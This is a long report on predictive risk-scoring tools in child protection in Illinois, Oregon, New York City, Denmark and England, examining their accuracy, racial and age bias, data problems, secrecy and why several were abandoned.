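In 2017 the Chicago Tribune found that Illinois's software had given 4,100 children a 90% or greater probability of death or injury. For 369 children the figure was 100%, according to Gizmodo's *Illinois Scraps Child Abuse Prediction Software for Not ‘Predicting Much’*. The Chronicle of Social Change quotes the Tribune's report that caseworkers were "alarmed and overwhelmed by alerts".

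If these had been real probabilities, at least 3,690 of the 4,100 children would have died or suffered serious injury within two years, including all 369 in the top group. Eckerd said the scores instead showed how closely a child matched past cases of death or severe harm, and its spokesman admitted to the Associated Press (2017) that the wording was confusing. A close match can still mean a low risk, because many children who come to no harm have files similar to those of the few who die.

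Eckerd Connects also objected that the 4,100 alerts were less than 3% of the more than 150,000 cases it had analysed over two years. That is a reasonable point, since New York City checks about 6% of investigations each year, but it uses reviewers for this rather than caseworkers. If each alert needed four hours of reading, phone calls and discussion, the 4,100 alerts would take 16,400 hours, or about four people working full time for two years. A small review team could manage that, but caseworkers had to fit it around their work with other families.

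Illinois is the clearest case of a score adding to caseload pressure, although the evidence comes from news reports, not measurements of caseworkers' time. The alerts could also have led to algorithm aversion if caseworkers checked one after another without finding an emergency.

The software also failed to flag several children who died. Two of them, Semaj Crosby and Itachi Boyle, were under two years old. The agency had investigated allegations about both more than once and referred them for "intact family" services, which are for families whose children remain at home. The Tribune found data entry errors in both cases. It also found that for many children the program didn't link investigations to cases about their siblings or other adults in the home. And because the agency had to erase allegations it judged unfounded, the model could have no record of a family the agency had repeatedly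 investigated and cleared.

Beverly Walker, the director of the Illinois Department of Children and Family Services, ended the $366,000 programme in December 2017, saying that it "didn't seem to be predicting much". The deaths show that the system missed some children in great danger. To work out how often it did so, one would need to know what share of all the children who died or were seriously injured had high scores, and neither Walker's comments nor Eckerd's reply included that figure. Eckerd blamed the state's faulty data and believed that accurate records would have produced different results, which is plausible but untested.

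Walker may have had other reasons to end the contract. Her predecessor, George Sheldon, had awarded it without competitive bidding. He resigned in June 2017 amid controversy, some of it over contracts he had awarded to former associates.

The department then set out to improve how it linked investigations, and considered asking for a change in the law so that it could keep unproven allegations. Longer records might have helped both the model and the caseworkers, but they also burden families. Jasmine Mitchell, a mother whom New York City's agency investigated twice without finding grounds for the allegations, complained in The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025), "I'm still in the database."

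### Oregon: a fairness correction and a return to checklists

Oregon's Department of Human Services introduced its Safety at Screening Tool in 2018 to help hotline workers decide which referrals to investigate. Oregon DHS (2019) describes it as an expanded version of Allegheny County's tool, modified to suit the state's data, policies and aim of providing services equitably.

The tool estimated two probabilities for each child, which Oregon DHS's *Safety Along the Life of a Case* calls "Assignment" and "Placement". Assignment was the chance that the child would be named within two years in another report that staff assigned for investigation. Placement was the chance that the child would be removed from home within two years. The tool based both estimates on the current report and a year and a half of administrative data.

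Both outcomes depend partly on the agency. Allegheny County's old re-referral score counted any new referral, but Oregon's Assignment outcome counted a new report only if staff decided it deserved a response. A model trained on that outcome would therefore learn some of how staff screen reports.

The developers also added a fairness correction, meant to reduce racial disparities in the tool's results. One common method is to use a different cut-off score for each group. In an invented example, groups A and B each contain 1,000 children, and the agency later removes 100 children in group A and 50 in group B from their homes. With a single cut-off, the model wrongly flags 270 of the other 900 children in group A (30%) and 190 of the other 950 in group B (20%). Raising group A's cut-off until its rate of wrong flags is also 20% spares 90 children a needless investigation. But the model then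 flags only 60 of the 100 group A children whom the agency later removes, down from 70.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a needless investigation does compared with missing a child at risk. The method also treats recorded removals as correct. If the agency removes children from group A too readily, some of the "correct" flags are for children who should have stayed at home, even if error rates are equal across groups. Staff can respond differently to the same flag for different families.

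In spring 2022 the Associated Press reported on research showing that Allegheny County's tool had flagged a disproportionate number of Black children. Ron Wyden, a US senator from Oregon who had long been concerned about the state's own algorithms, contacted the department again with questions about racial bias, according to TheGrio's *Oregon drops tool that used a child abuse algorithm* (2022).

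On 19 May the department's deputy director told staff by email that they would stop using the tool at the end of June, after "extensive analysis". According to the announcement, carried by New Hampshire Public Radio (2022), the aim was to reduce disparities in who gets investigated. The replacement was Structured Decision Making, a set of checklists that many American agencies already used (Tech Newsday, *Oregon Scraps AI Tool Used In Child Welfare System*, 2022).

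The department's spokesman, Jake Sunderland, gave a more practical explanation. He said the algorithm would "no longer be necessary" because it couldn't be used with the new screening process, and he declined to give further details. The timing suggests that the criticism of Allegheny County influenced the decision, but the public statements don't show whether Oregon's own tool had widened racial gaps or whether the fairness correction had worked. Switching to a checklist doesn't guarantee fairer decisions either, because a caseworker's opinion of a family can affect the answers.

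### New York City: a model that chooses which investigations to check

New York City's child protection agency, the Administration for Children's Services (ACS), has used a predictive model since May 2018. The agency's own analysts built it. Vice reports that the previous commissioner had been reluctant to use predictive modelling, but a new commissioner pressed ahead after public outrage over the deaths of two young children whom the agency had known about.

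New York City called its model the Severe Harm Predictive Model in its 2021 disclosure of algorithmic tools, and now calls it the Accelerated Safety Analysis Protocol Tool. The latest disclosure, NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), explains how it works. On the tenth day of an investigation, the model estimates each child's chance of having a substantiated allegation of physical or sexual abuse within the next 24 months. The highest estimate among the children becomes the investigation's score. The Administration for Children's Services (ACS) handles about 50,000 investigations a year, but its quality assurance unit can review only about 3,000, so it reviews those with the highest scores.

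If the reviewers find that investigators have skipped a required step, they contact the field office and check that it fixes the problem. The Markup, which obtained the agency's internal audit of the model, reports that a senior specialist may go further, holding an "action meeting" and telling investigators to interview relatives and other contacts, consult lawyers or clinical experts, or refer the family to services. Staff still make the decisions, but a high estimate can bring a family considerably more scrutiny.

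### What the model knows about a family

The internal audit and the city's 2026 disclosure describe the model differently, partly because ACS retrained it in 2025.

| | Version in the internal audit | Version in the 2026 disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Training cases | Cases from 2013 and 2014 | Closed investigations from 2012 to 2022 |
| Inputs | 279 variables, including past reports, previous injuries, neighbourhood, mother's age, siblings, and caretakers' physical and mental health | The agency's own records of past and current involvement, including time in foster care |
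| Cases scored | Investigations | Investigations and cases on the city's alternative response track |

The older version also used the number of calls about a child and their length in minutes. According to Defector, it also considered the state of the home, the family's "financial resource management" and whether the parent had suffered abuse as a child. The 2026 disclosure doesn't list individual variables, so it is unclear whether a family's neighbourhood still affects its estimate, as it could if the agency's own records contain an address.

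Karlena Hamblin, a Brooklyn mother who spoke to The Markup, has much of the history that the older version used. She grew up in foster care, sought psychiatric treatment after the birth of her first child, and lost him to foster care in 2017. ACS began planning for her second child while she was still pregnant. Her file also records that she has support from relatives and friends and "advocates well for herself and her children". She doesn't know whether the model ever flagged her.

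### The agency's own findings on bias

The agency's analysts acknowledged in the audit that the training data probably contained "some implicit and systemic biases", because ACS investigates some families at disproportionate rates. The model didn't use race directly, but the analysts accepted that variables such as geography could partly stand in for it. People report Black families to ACS at seven times the rate of white families, according to The Markup, and earlier calls count towards the model's estimate.

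The analysts also wrote that the model's predictions about individual cases "are more likely to be incorrect than correct", because severe harm is rare. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are flagged correctly, is therefore below 50%. That level of accuracy is acceptable for choosing which investigations to check, but a wrongly flagged family may still face more interviews and more calls to people who know them.

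According to the audit, the model identified past cases that ended in harm better than the agency's earlier selection rules, such as choosing cases with a child under one or a caretaker who had abused drugs or alcohol. ACS also told state auditors that the model had outperformed experienced caseworkers, with fewer false positives and fairer results across racial groups. City & State (2023) reported that the auditors, from State Comptroller Tom DiNapoli's office, saw evidence that ACS took steps against bias. But Vice notes that the agency could not produce logs of its bias tests or say how often it ran them, so outsiders can't check the comparison with caseworkers.

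Anjana Samant, a lawyer at the ACLU, questioned the use of substantiated allegations as the outcome to predict, much as Keddell had in New Zealand, and noted that caseworkers have had broad leeway to define abuse. Retraining doesn't remove this problem, and it may create a feedback loop. The new training data runs to 2022, so it includes more than four years in which the model was already selecting cases for extra review. The loop arises if reviewers pushed investigators to find abuse they would otherwise have missed.

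ACS has not studied whether the extra review changes what happens to families, including whether it leads to removals. Its spokeswoman, Marisa Kaufman, said an experiment to test this wasn't feasible. A full experiment might be difficult, but because ACS limits reviews to about 3,000, investigations just above the cutoff get one and those just below don't, although their estimated risks are almost equal. Comparing later injuries and removals in the two groups would give some idea of the review's effect.

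### Who learns about the score

ACS does not tell families, their lawyers or its own caseworkers when the model flags a case. Nila Natarajan of Brooklyn Defender Services, which represents parents in family court, said her office sees no sign in the evidence it receives that ACS used such a tool. Several lawyers, advocates and parents first heard of it from The Markup. The city had disclosed the model in its yearly reports, but only briefly at first.

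According to the 2026 disclosure, even the quality assurance staff don't see the scores, which prevents them from anchoring on a number. But they could still infer that a family ranks near the top, because the unit chooses its cases that way. An investigator who hears from the unit could draw the same conclusion, and Samant warned that the tool might pressure caseworkers to substantiate an allegation.

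Hiding the score also makes errors harder to catch. Allegheny County's screeners could compare a faulty score with the family's records, even if they didn't always notice the fault. In New York, a wrongly low estimate keeps an investigation off the review list, and neither the investigator nor the reviewer sees the score. Families can't correct a wrong record if they don't know that the model used it. The digital rights group EFF argues that the secrecy makes it difficult to challenge the extra scrutiny.

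When state auditors asked whether the public could complain about the model, ACS replied that "there would be no basis for a complaint" because the model only sets priorities for review. That reply is less convincing because the review itself can affect families. The New York Civil Liberties Union supports a state bill, the Digital Fairness Act, which would require agencies to tell people about automated decision tools used on them and let them contest the decisions.

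City-wide oversight was still incomplete in 2026. In a follow-up audit dated 27 August, the comptroller's office found that the city had only partly carried out its 2023 recommendations. The unfinished work included rules for monitoring accuracy and bias, according to Smart Cities Dive. The city also lacked a formal process for public concerns about AI, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, due by June, is supposed to assess agencies' tools and handle complaints. City Hall said in July that the budget included six positions for it, but had announced nothing further by the end of August.

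### Five more models at the same agency

ACS now reports six predictive tools, and some could help families or reduce caseload pressure. One forecasts each borough's caseload for the next 12 months, so managers can send newly trained caseworkers where they will be needed. Another estimates which families receiving prevention services are likely to apply for a homeless shelter, and helps the agency offer them 100 housing vouchers. A wrong score may mean a family misses out on a voucher, but it doesn't lead to an investigation.

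Another tool, introduced in February 2025, scores children about 100 days after their family begins prevention services. Senior staff use the scores to decide which families' planning meetings a specialist should attend. ACS describes its models as a way to direct support to the families who need it most. Critics doubt that this support is always welcome or voluntary. Kiara Harris, a mother who had experienced domestic violence, told Defector that she accepted services because she feared she might lose her child if she refused. She had hoped for nappies and other basics, but got frequent unannounced visits.

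### Where the United States stands in late 2026

At least 26 American jurisdictions have considered or used AI-driven tools in child protection, according to *Biomedical Surveillance in the Child Welfare System* (Washington, 2025). That count includes places that only considered a tool, so it is a poor guide to how many children now receive a score.

California began testing a model in 2016 to identify the highest-risk calls to its hotlines, but abandoned it after a three-year pilot. A state report concluded that the tool would not make children safer and could increase racial bias, according to The Markup, citing reporting by The Imprint. Los Angeles County began piloting its own tool, which sorts cases by estimated risk, in 2021. In 2024 the county said that it had found no increase in racial bias during the pilot and would adopt the tool permanently. If the county's analysis is sound,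 it answers one common objection, but it isn't evidence that children became safer.

The federal government now encourages states to use prediction. President Trump's November 2025 executive order on foster care promotes predictive analytics and AI for tasks including recruiting foster carers and matching them with children. These tasks differ from scoring a family at the hotline, and the evidence from screening tools doesn't show whether a model would do them well. In May 2026 the Administration for Children and Families, part of the US health department, announced $6 million to expand states' use of technology, "including predictive analytics", according to Defector.

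Supporters, including ACS, argue that prediction helps agencies put limited staff and services where they are most needed. Richard Wexler, who runs the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform, replies that if an agency mistakes a family's poverty for neglect, it may make the same mistake a year later, and the model's prediction will then seem correct.

The federal sum of $6 million is small for a whole country. Illinois paid $366,000 for its programme, so the federal money would cover about 16 contracts of that size, not counting the cost of staff to review flagged cases.

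## Denmark: four models, none fully adopted

Danish municipalities run child protection, and the law gives them 24 hours to assess each referral. Villumsen, Rosholm and colleagues (2024) explain in *Ethical considerations in research when building predictive risk modelling* that a social worker must decide within this time whether the child is in acute danger, and act at once if so. If not, the municipality must still assess the risk more broadly.

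The deadline dates from a 2013 reform, which followed scandals in which municipalities had failed to act on referrals about severe sexual abuse. Reforms of that period also gave professionals a wider duty to report concerns. Referrals rose from 97,288 in 2015 to 138,099 in 2021, with almost all of the increase by 2019. That year's referrals concerned about 79,000 children, or 6% of all children in Denmark.

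Ratner and Schrøder, in *Ethical Plateaus in Danish Child Protection Services*, studied all four Danish attempts to use risk scores between 2017 and 2022. Drawing on 39 interviews and 63 project documents, they found that no municipality had fully implemented any of the four models. Two of the municipalities have pseudonyms in the study, and this report calls them X and Y. Other English-language research can leave the impression that Denmark does use risk scores. Jørgensen and Nissen (2022), in *Making sense of decision support systems*, list it among the countries that have developed and implemented such systems, and Hansen, Sinatra and Sekara (2024), in *Failing Our Youngest*, open their audit of one Danish model by referring to its "adoption".

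| Project | Purpose | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| Gladsaxe | Find families at risk before anyone refers them | Stopped before the model was finished |
| Decision Support | Score a child after a referral | Tried on 208 cases in two municipalities |
| Municipality X | Pick out urgent referrals | Ran in the background, without affecting decisions |
| Municipality Y | Find referrals in an email inbox | Used for a time, then switched off |

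### Gladsaxe's plan to act before a referral

Managers in Gladsaxe, a suburb of Copenhagen, thought referrals came too late. In *Algorithmic constructions of risk* (Ratner and Elmholdt, 2023), a project manager says the municipality could see early signs of trouble, such as missed dental appointments or a parent's mental illness, but did nothing until the child was about eight. The signs were scattered across departments. For example, the employment service was often the first to learn that a long-term unemployed woman was pregnant, but had no routine way to tell child protection.

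The planned model would combine these records, which included parents' employment, substance abuse and health, as well as children's dental care, daycare and special education. By November 2018 the project was working with 44 possible risk indicators from nine sources. The model would predict whether a child would be removed from home, and a social worker would assess each flagged case before offering the family voluntary help. Like New Zealand's newborn model, it could flag a family that nobody had ever reported.

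The press presented the idea as a points system. In March 2018 the newspaper Politiken ran a headline saying that the government would monitor all families with children and hand out points. But the municipality planned to use a decision tree, which sorts families through a series of questions. A simple points system adds the same amount for a missed dental appointment in every family, while a decision tree can ignore the appointment unless, say, the parents are also long-term unemployed. With either method, an official may contact a family because of ordinary facts about the parents.

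Managers argued that the software would protect privacy, because staff would see only the families it flagged. They illustrated this with a picture of a "statistical black hole" into which everyone else's data disappeared. Restricting what staff could see would limit snooping, but the municipality would still analyse the records of families who had given it no reason for concern.

Most flags would probably have been false alarms. About 4% of Danish children are in care at some point in childhood. If a model flagged 60% of those children and 10% of the rest, as in the invented agency at the start, only one flag in five would be correct. Voluntary help makes such errors less harmful, but only if parents feel free to refuse it.

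### The exemption and the "ghetto plan"

Danish law required citizens' consent before a municipality could merge data from different welfare departments. Gladsaxe asked the Ministry of the Interior for an exemption under a national programme that let selected municipalities apply for exemptions from regulations. To Gladsaxe's surprise, the ministry refused because it liked the idea so much that it wanted to change the law for every municipality.

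In March 2018 the government cited Gladsaxe's application in its plan to combat so-called ghettos. The government wanted to use the tool to find children whose parents came from countries where violence in child-rearing is legal. Managers had presented the project as early help, but it had now become part of a policy aimed at minorities. Newspapers wrote about "data-surveillance" of families, and several political parties withdrew their support for the profiling.

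This left Gladsaxe without an exemption or a new law, and the municipality put the project on hold indefinitely. The model never reached caseworkers, so nobody knows how accurate it would have been or whether families would have accepted the help.

### How Decision Support calculated a score

Meanwhile, economists at Aarhus University and social work researchers at VIA University College were building a model for children who had already been referred. Allegheny County's tool inspired the model, which they called Decision Support. One of the social work researchers told Ratner and Elmholdt that caseworkers' judgement of referrals is called discretion, but "in reality, it's guesswork".

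The developers used about 120,000 referrals from 2014 and 2015, held by Statistics Denmark. They counted a child as maltreated if at least one of three things happened within 180 days of the referral:

- The municipality placed the child in foster care or another home.
- It received a severe referral, meaning one about physical or sexual abuse, a parent's substance abuse or a crime committed by the child.
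- It started a preventive measure under the Social Services Act.

These are very different events. Preventive measures range from practical help and places in youth clubs to foster care, and the documentation doesn't specify which ones counted. A crime by a teenager is a poor measure of maltreatment, though it may be a sign of trouble at home, and including it tends to raise the scores of older children.

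The team started with almost 300 variables and compared three types of model, which performed about equally well. They chose the most transparent one, post-LASSO. It selects variables with LASSO, the method behind later versions of Allegheny's tool, and then sets their weights with an ordinary linear regression. The final model kept only nine variables: the child's age, two counts of recent referrals, three types of severe referral, recent interventions and two counts of past placements.

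The regression produced a raw number for each child. The developers ranked these numbers and divided them into ten equal groups, so a score of 10 meant the highest tenth of past referrals. Caseworkers saw the score on a green-to-red scale, without a recommended decision, and were to weigh it alongside everything else they knew about the family.

### What caseworkers did with the scores

The municipalities of Silkeborg and Hjørring tried the model from November 2018 to February 2019. Social workers rated each child's risk, then saw the model's score and could revise their rating. According to Villumsen and colleagues, who include members of the development team, the municipalities had already made their decisions about these referrals, so the scores could not affect what happened to the children. Nobody told the families that an algorithm was scoring their cases.

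A researcher from the project observed and interviewed the social workers. According to Hansen and colleagues' summary of her findings, the workers changed their rating in 21% of cases after seeing the model's score. In one case, a social worker rated a 16-year-old who had committed a crime at 4, then raised the rating to 8 after the model gave a 10.

In another case, a social worker gave a rating of 9 to a two-year-old referred for suspected neglect. The model gave a 1, the lowest possible score, but the worker kept the 9. If the worker was right, following the model's score would have been dangerous, but there is no record of what later happened to either child.

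The 21% figure is close to the roughly 15% of decisions that workers changed in New Zealand's simulation. It doesn't measure whether the revised ratings were better, and the other 79% includes cases where the worker's rating already matched the model's.

Some disagreement was also inevitable because the workers and the model used the scale differently. About half of the workers' final ratings were between 5 and 7, and very few were at either end. The model was designed to give each number to a tenth of past referrals. A worker who kept 10 for emergencies could easily misread a 10 from the model.

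In interviews, caseworkers wanted help with the volume of referrals, but they said they had to judge both whether each child was safe now and what would happen in the long run if the family got no help. A forecast of official action over six months doesn't answer the first question, which has a 24-hour deadline.

### How the auditors rebuilt the model

Hansen and colleagues obtained the model's formula through a freedom of information request, but not the data behind it. The developers described their training steps by email and declined to share the code or the evaluation results. The auditors could therefore calculate the score for any hypothetical child, but could not check how often the scores had been right.

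The formula adds a term for each of the nine variables to a constant:

raw score = 0.1175 + *w*₁(*x*₁ − *m*₁)/*s*₁ + … + *w*₉(*x*₉ − *m*₉)/*s*₉

Here *x* is the child's value on a variable, *m* and *s* are the variable's average and standard deviation in the data, and *w* is its weight. For age, the weight is 0.0541, the average 9.63 years and the standard deviation 4.83 years. Dividing 0.0541 by 4.83 gives 0.0112, the amount each year of age adds to the raw score. The same calculation for the other variables shows how heavily age counts compared with them.

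| Fact about the child | Added to raw score | Equivalent in years of age |
|---|---|---|
| One earlier referral in the past 90 days | 0.044 | 4 |
| Current referral is about a crime by the child | 0.060 | 5 |
| One intervention in the past 180 days | 0.065 | 6 |
| Current referral is about a parent's substance abuse | 0.102 | 9 |
| Current referral is about physical or sexual abuse of the child | 0.148 | 13 |

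Being 17 rather than a newborn adds 0.19, more than a report of sexual abuse does. With every other variable at zero, a newborn scores 1 and a 17-year-old scores 8. Every child over 13 scores at least 6.

Each variable in the formula is measured from its average, so the constant should be close to the share of past referrals that were followed by one of the three outcomes, about 12%. The highest score, 10, begins at a raw score of 0.237, or a risk of roughly 24%, so a child with that score was still more likely than not to have none of the outcomes.

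The 12% also casts doubt on one of the audit's estimates. Hansen and colleagues estimated from public statistics that about 70% of the children in the data would be classed as maltreated if every preventive measure counted. The constant suggests that the developers used a much narrower definition, which probably excluded youth clubs and similar support.

### Inconsistent scores for invented children

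Hansen and colleagues illustrate the effect of age with three invented children, none of whom has a history with the municipality. The last column of this table uses the same formula but doesn't count the current referral as a past one.

| Child | Score in the audit | Score without counting the current referral |
|---|---|---|
| 17-year-old, no referral | 8 | 8 |
| 12-year-old, one referral, for example for skipping school | 7 | 5 |
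| Newborn, one referral for parents' substance abuse | 6 | 4 |

The first example is somewhat artificial, because the tool scored children only after a referral. But the two-year-old in the pilot suggests that the tool worked more like the last column. That child scored 1, and the score would have been at least 2 if the model had counted the current referral as a past one. If so, a 17-year-old with a first, minor referral would also score 8, while the newborn would score only 4, and the problem for young children would have been worse than the audit's examples suggest.

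The model learned this pattern from officials' past decisions. Danish authorities mostly place older children in care, and schools send more referrals than daycare centres do. Age may therefore predict placement well but danger poorly. A baby can't tell a teacher about abuse, and depends far more than a teenager does on a parent who may be drunk.

Hansen and colleagues also criticise a variable that lowers the score of a child who has been in care during the past year. This hardly matters, because the reduction is only about 0.001 and the same placement adds 0.028 through the five-year count.

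### How much the leaked test data mattered

The Decision Support team set aside 30% of their data for testing, but calculated the averages and standard deviations before splitting it. Information from the test cases therefore leaked into training. Hansen and colleagues warn that the reported accuracy was probably too high, and cite research in which errors of this kind changed the AUC by as much as 0.35.

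The steps were in the wrong order, but this is unlikely to have had anything like that effect here. With about 120,000 referrals, leaving out the test cases would typically change the average age by only a few days. Rescaling a variable also does not change the predictions of an ordinary linear regression, although it can slightly affect which variables LASSO selects.

A bigger leak could have come from children with several referrals. If the developers split the data by referral, some children would have been in both the training set and the test set. Allegheny County had to lower its first accuracy figures because of a similar problem with siblings. The documentation doesn't make clear whether this happened in Denmark.

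The only accuracy figure for this generation of the model is an AUC of 0.749, from a version that preceded the pilot. Even if that figure is right, it measures how well the model predicted the developers' mixed set of outcomes and doesn't show whether the model ranked babies and teenagers sensibly by the danger they faced.

### The developers' reply and the second model

Therese Moreau Hansen, the audit's first author, had found the age problem years earlier while writing her bachelor's thesis. In 2021 the Danish magazine Zetland reported her finding that the model gave a sexually abused two-year-old a 7 and a twelve-year-old a 10. The developers replied in the article's comments that "there may be an issue we have not been aware of" (Ratner and Thylstrup 2024, *Citizens’ data afterlives*). They had checked for bias by gender and ethnicity but not by age. They do not appear to have answered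 the 2024 audit directly.

In the second version of the model, the developers ranked children only against others of the same age, so a tenth of newborns score 10, as do a tenth of one-year-olds, and so on. Babies no longer get low scores just because of their age, but scores become harder to compare across ages. If the authorities still remove teenagers more often, a teenager who scores 10 would be more likely to be removed than a baby who scores 10. That would conflict with the developers' test of fairness, which requires children with the same score to have the same removal rate whatever their group.

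Unlike the first, the second version predicted only removal from home within 120 days. It used referrals from April 2016 to December 2017 and a method called XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. Its AUC was 0.859, compared with 0.839 for a simple logistic regression, so the developers gave up a model that people could read for a fairly small gain in accuracy. *Predictive risk modeling for child maltreatment detection and enhanced decision-making* (Rosholm, Bodilsen and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the team, reports an AUC above 0.87 on a larger set of referrals.

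The new tests were sounder in one respect, because no child was in both the training and test sets. The sets contained 63,303 and 27,341 different children, which add up to the 90,644 in the whole dataset. The developers also compared the scores with records not used in training. Children with higher scores had more fractures, damaged teeth, mental illness and unlawful school absence, even among those not placed outside the home. This is evidence that the model captured some real hardship as well as officials' habits.

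Villumsen and colleagues also found that, among referrals that had raised no concern during the investigation but later led to a removal, 60% were in the top fifth of predicted risk. A score might have prompted someone to look at those children again. But this figure doesn't show how many other children in the top fifth stayed safely at home.

The team left out the family's social and economic position, and found that the authorities were less likely to remove children from better-off families than other children with the same score. They see possible bias in this, but acknowledge that a family with money and helpful relatives may be able to keep a child safe in ways the data don't record.

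### Why the second model never reached real cases

The second version would have come with an information sheet listing every fact the model had used, and would also have shown which facts had done most to raise or lower the score. This could have helped caseworkers avoid double counting, because they could see which records the score already included. The developers deliberately left out the current referral, so caseworkers would have had to combine it with the score themselves. The developers wanted the screen to be visible in meetings with families so that parents could challenge it too.

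They planned a second pilot and then a randomised trial. But a technology magazine had called the project a shadow version of the Gladsaxe model in January 2020, and criticism continued after Zetland's report. In the summer of 2021, a legal scholar argued that the tool was unlawful because caseworkers have to consider which information they need about each child, and software that collects the same data for everyone skips that step.

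The state's lawyers had approved the project and confirmed their opinion in March 2022. The researchers still decided in June to stop testing on real cases, because they thought the legal basis was too uncertain and expected more criticism if they continued. They planned to use only artificial cases in workshops with caseworkers. Hansen and colleagues wanted an independent audit before any new pilot.

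The public criticism exposed a serious fault and protected families from a tool that may not have been legal. It also ended the trial that might have shown whether the corrected version helped children or misled the people assessing them.

### Copenhagen's search for urgent referrals

Other municipalities tried to avoid the controversy by using software for a narrower task. Copenhagen, where referrals had risen by 57% between 2015 and 2019, built a tool to pick out the urgent ones. A neural network compared the text of each referral with about 15,000 earlier ones that social workers had marked as acute or not acute. The tool didn't use family records or predict a child's future. Copenhagen may be one of the two municipalities to which Ratner and Schrøder gave pseudonyms.

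If the person making the referral had ticked a box for suspected violence, the software marked the referral as acute without reading the text. Otherwise the network was supposed to sort it into red, yellow or green. The developers couldn't reliably separate yellow from green, and in a later test the software missed 9 acute cases out of 444. In response, they merged yellow with red, so that the software would assign red whenever there was any sign of urgency.

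This made the software less likely to miss a child in danger, but it also marked more referrals as urgent. That undermined its original purpose, which was to help staff short of time see which referrals could wait. A digital consultant on the project told Jørgensen and Nissen that a false alarm "is not an error", though he accepted that it took time from another urgent case.

Social workers at one local centre tried the tool for three months in 2021. The municipality's evaluation concluded that it made no significant difference. Sorting a referral took them an hour at most, and they didn't find it difficult. The managers and data scientists had spent a long time defining a problem that these workers didn't think they had. But the municipality had picked a well-organised centre as a safe place for a test, and a struggling centre might have found the tool more useful.

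The evaluation also found that new and inexperienced workers consulted the software's categories more than others, especially when many referrals were coming in. This is one of the few field observations that fit the idea that caseload pressure makes people rely on a machine. However, it comes from one office, without published numbers, and the workers who consulted the categories did not necessarily defer to them.

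### The two smaller projects

Municipality X, which received about 7,000 referrals a year, also started work in 2019 on software to identify urgent ones. Its managers knew about the Gladsaxe controversy and worried about automation bias, so they ran the model in the background and showed caseworkers its categories only at weekly meetings, after the workers had set their priorities. This kept the software from influencing decisions, so it couldn't help with them either. Accuracy was fairly low and caseworkers didn't trust the model. The municipality kept it running mainly so its IT staff could learn from it.

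In municipality Y, the software only searched an inbox for referrals and marked those with words that suggested urgency. The project manager named it Naomi Notifications and introduced it as a new colleague who was still learning. She hoped caseworkers would correct its mistakes, but they treated it as a search function and saw no reason to train it.

The municipality did not extend the software to other departments after a European court ruling made the software's American cloud service a legal problem. Staff had already stopped using it because it was marking emails incorrectly when a new manager asked in 2022 what it cost. It cost 40,000 kroner a year, and the municipality switched it off.

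### A new law on AI in casework

There is no sign of a new Danish risk score for children since 2024, although a small local trial could easily go unnoticed. However, in September 2026, Computerworld's *Ekspert* (2026) reported on a draft law that would make it easier for public authorities to use AI on citizens' data and to support casework. Critics said it did not set clear enough requirements for human control. A month later, Computerworld's *AI buldrer ind i den kommunale sagsbehandling* (2026) described AI as seriously on its way into municipal casework and included a warning from Marie Pallesgaard Vithen, deputy chair of the Danish Association of Social Workers.

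Clearer legal authority might have kept Gladsaxe's project and the Decision Support trials going. It would have made little difference at the Copenhagen centre, where social workers could already sort their referrals well within the 24 hours.

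## England: council models that were abandoned or failed their tests

English councils run child protection in their areas. From 2012 central government paid them for work that required merging records, which Gladsaxe in Denmark could not get permission to do. Several councils later used the combined records to predict which children were at risk.

### Why councils turned to prediction

Councils turned to predictive models mainly because they were short of money. *Datafied child welfare services* (Redden, Dencik and Warne, 2020) cites research showing that England cut its children's services by 20% in real terms over about ten years. Some councils had to reduce early help, the support they offer families before a crisis, even though they knew this could lead to more crises later. Software that picked out the families most likely to get into trouble seemed a way to make the remaining help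 go further. Reviews of child deaths in which services had overlooked a child at risk also pushed councils towards prediction, according to the University of Bristol's *The (problematic) rise of predictive analytics in children’s social care*.

The records came largely from the Troubled Families programme, which the government started in 2012 after the 2011 riots. It paid councils for finding families with several problems and showing that those families had improved. From 2015 a family had to meet two of six criteria to qualify, which included crime, truancy, unemployment and domestic abuse. No single department could check all of these, so councils combined their records with those of schools, the police and other agencies. Once a council had combined the records, using them to make predictions took fairly little extra work.

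The cuts also made it harder to do the work well. The Local Government Association's *Using predictive analytics in local public services* quotes a 2019 review by the Oxford Internet Institute, which found that council analysts spent almost all their time on reports the law required.

### How many councils use it

There is no public register of these systems, and the available counts measure different things. Redden and colleagues report that 53 councils across the United Kingdom used predictive analytics. The figure comes from a Cardiff University project, completed in 2018, that sent 423 freedom of information requests and searched government documents and news sites. But the project covered council services in general, including fraud detection. For child welfare, Redden and colleagues could name only six councils that had used or tried risk scoring: Bristol, Hackney, Newham, Somerset,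 Thurrock and Tower Hamlets. The University of Bristol page repeats the figure of 53 as though all of those councils scored children and families.

Michael Sanders, who ran the research organisation What Works for Children's Social Care, gave a much lower estimate in *We need to talk about machine learning*. He wrote that around 10 councils were using machine learning to identify which children's cases were risky, but didn't explain how he had arrived at the number. His organisation had not yet tested such models itself.

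In the most recent count, from 2021, Gillies, Gardner and colleagues asked councils whether they used data analytics in their services for children and families (*Freedom of Information Requests on the Use of Data Analytics*). Of 149 English councils, 76 said they did. The researchers concluded that few had a predictive model designed for child protection work, though many used software to flag and track families.

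The councils' answers were not very reliable. Every council in the Troubled Families programme had to link data, so the true number using data analytics must have been well above 76. Some councils avoided the question by defining "data analytics" narrowly. Thurrock denied using any predictive analytics in its children's services, but the data company Xantura presented the council on its website as a satisfied customer and said Xantura's software identified "relevant cohorts & risks".

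### Hackney's monthly list of families

Hackney, a borough in east London, started paying Xantura in 2015 and tried its Early Help Profiling System. The system combined records on domestic abuse, school attendance and exclusion, youth offending, antisocial behaviour, housing, debt and earlier contact with children's services. Xantura received the records with codes in place of names. When a family's estimated risk passed a threshold, the software identified the family to the professionals involved and produced a written summary of the reasons instead of a score.

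Steve Liddicott, a senior manager in Hackney's children's services, told Community Care, a news site for social workers, that by early 2018 the system was listing 10 to 20 families a month. The council then decided whether to act and which agency should do so. Liddicott said acting might only mean telling a school or another service already working with the family what else the family might need.

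Children and Young People Now's *Early Help Profiling System* puts the promised savings at £1.3 million a year for each council. Liddicott reasoned that a year in care cost "50-odd thousand" pounds per child, so the council could save a lot of money by keeping just a few children out of care.

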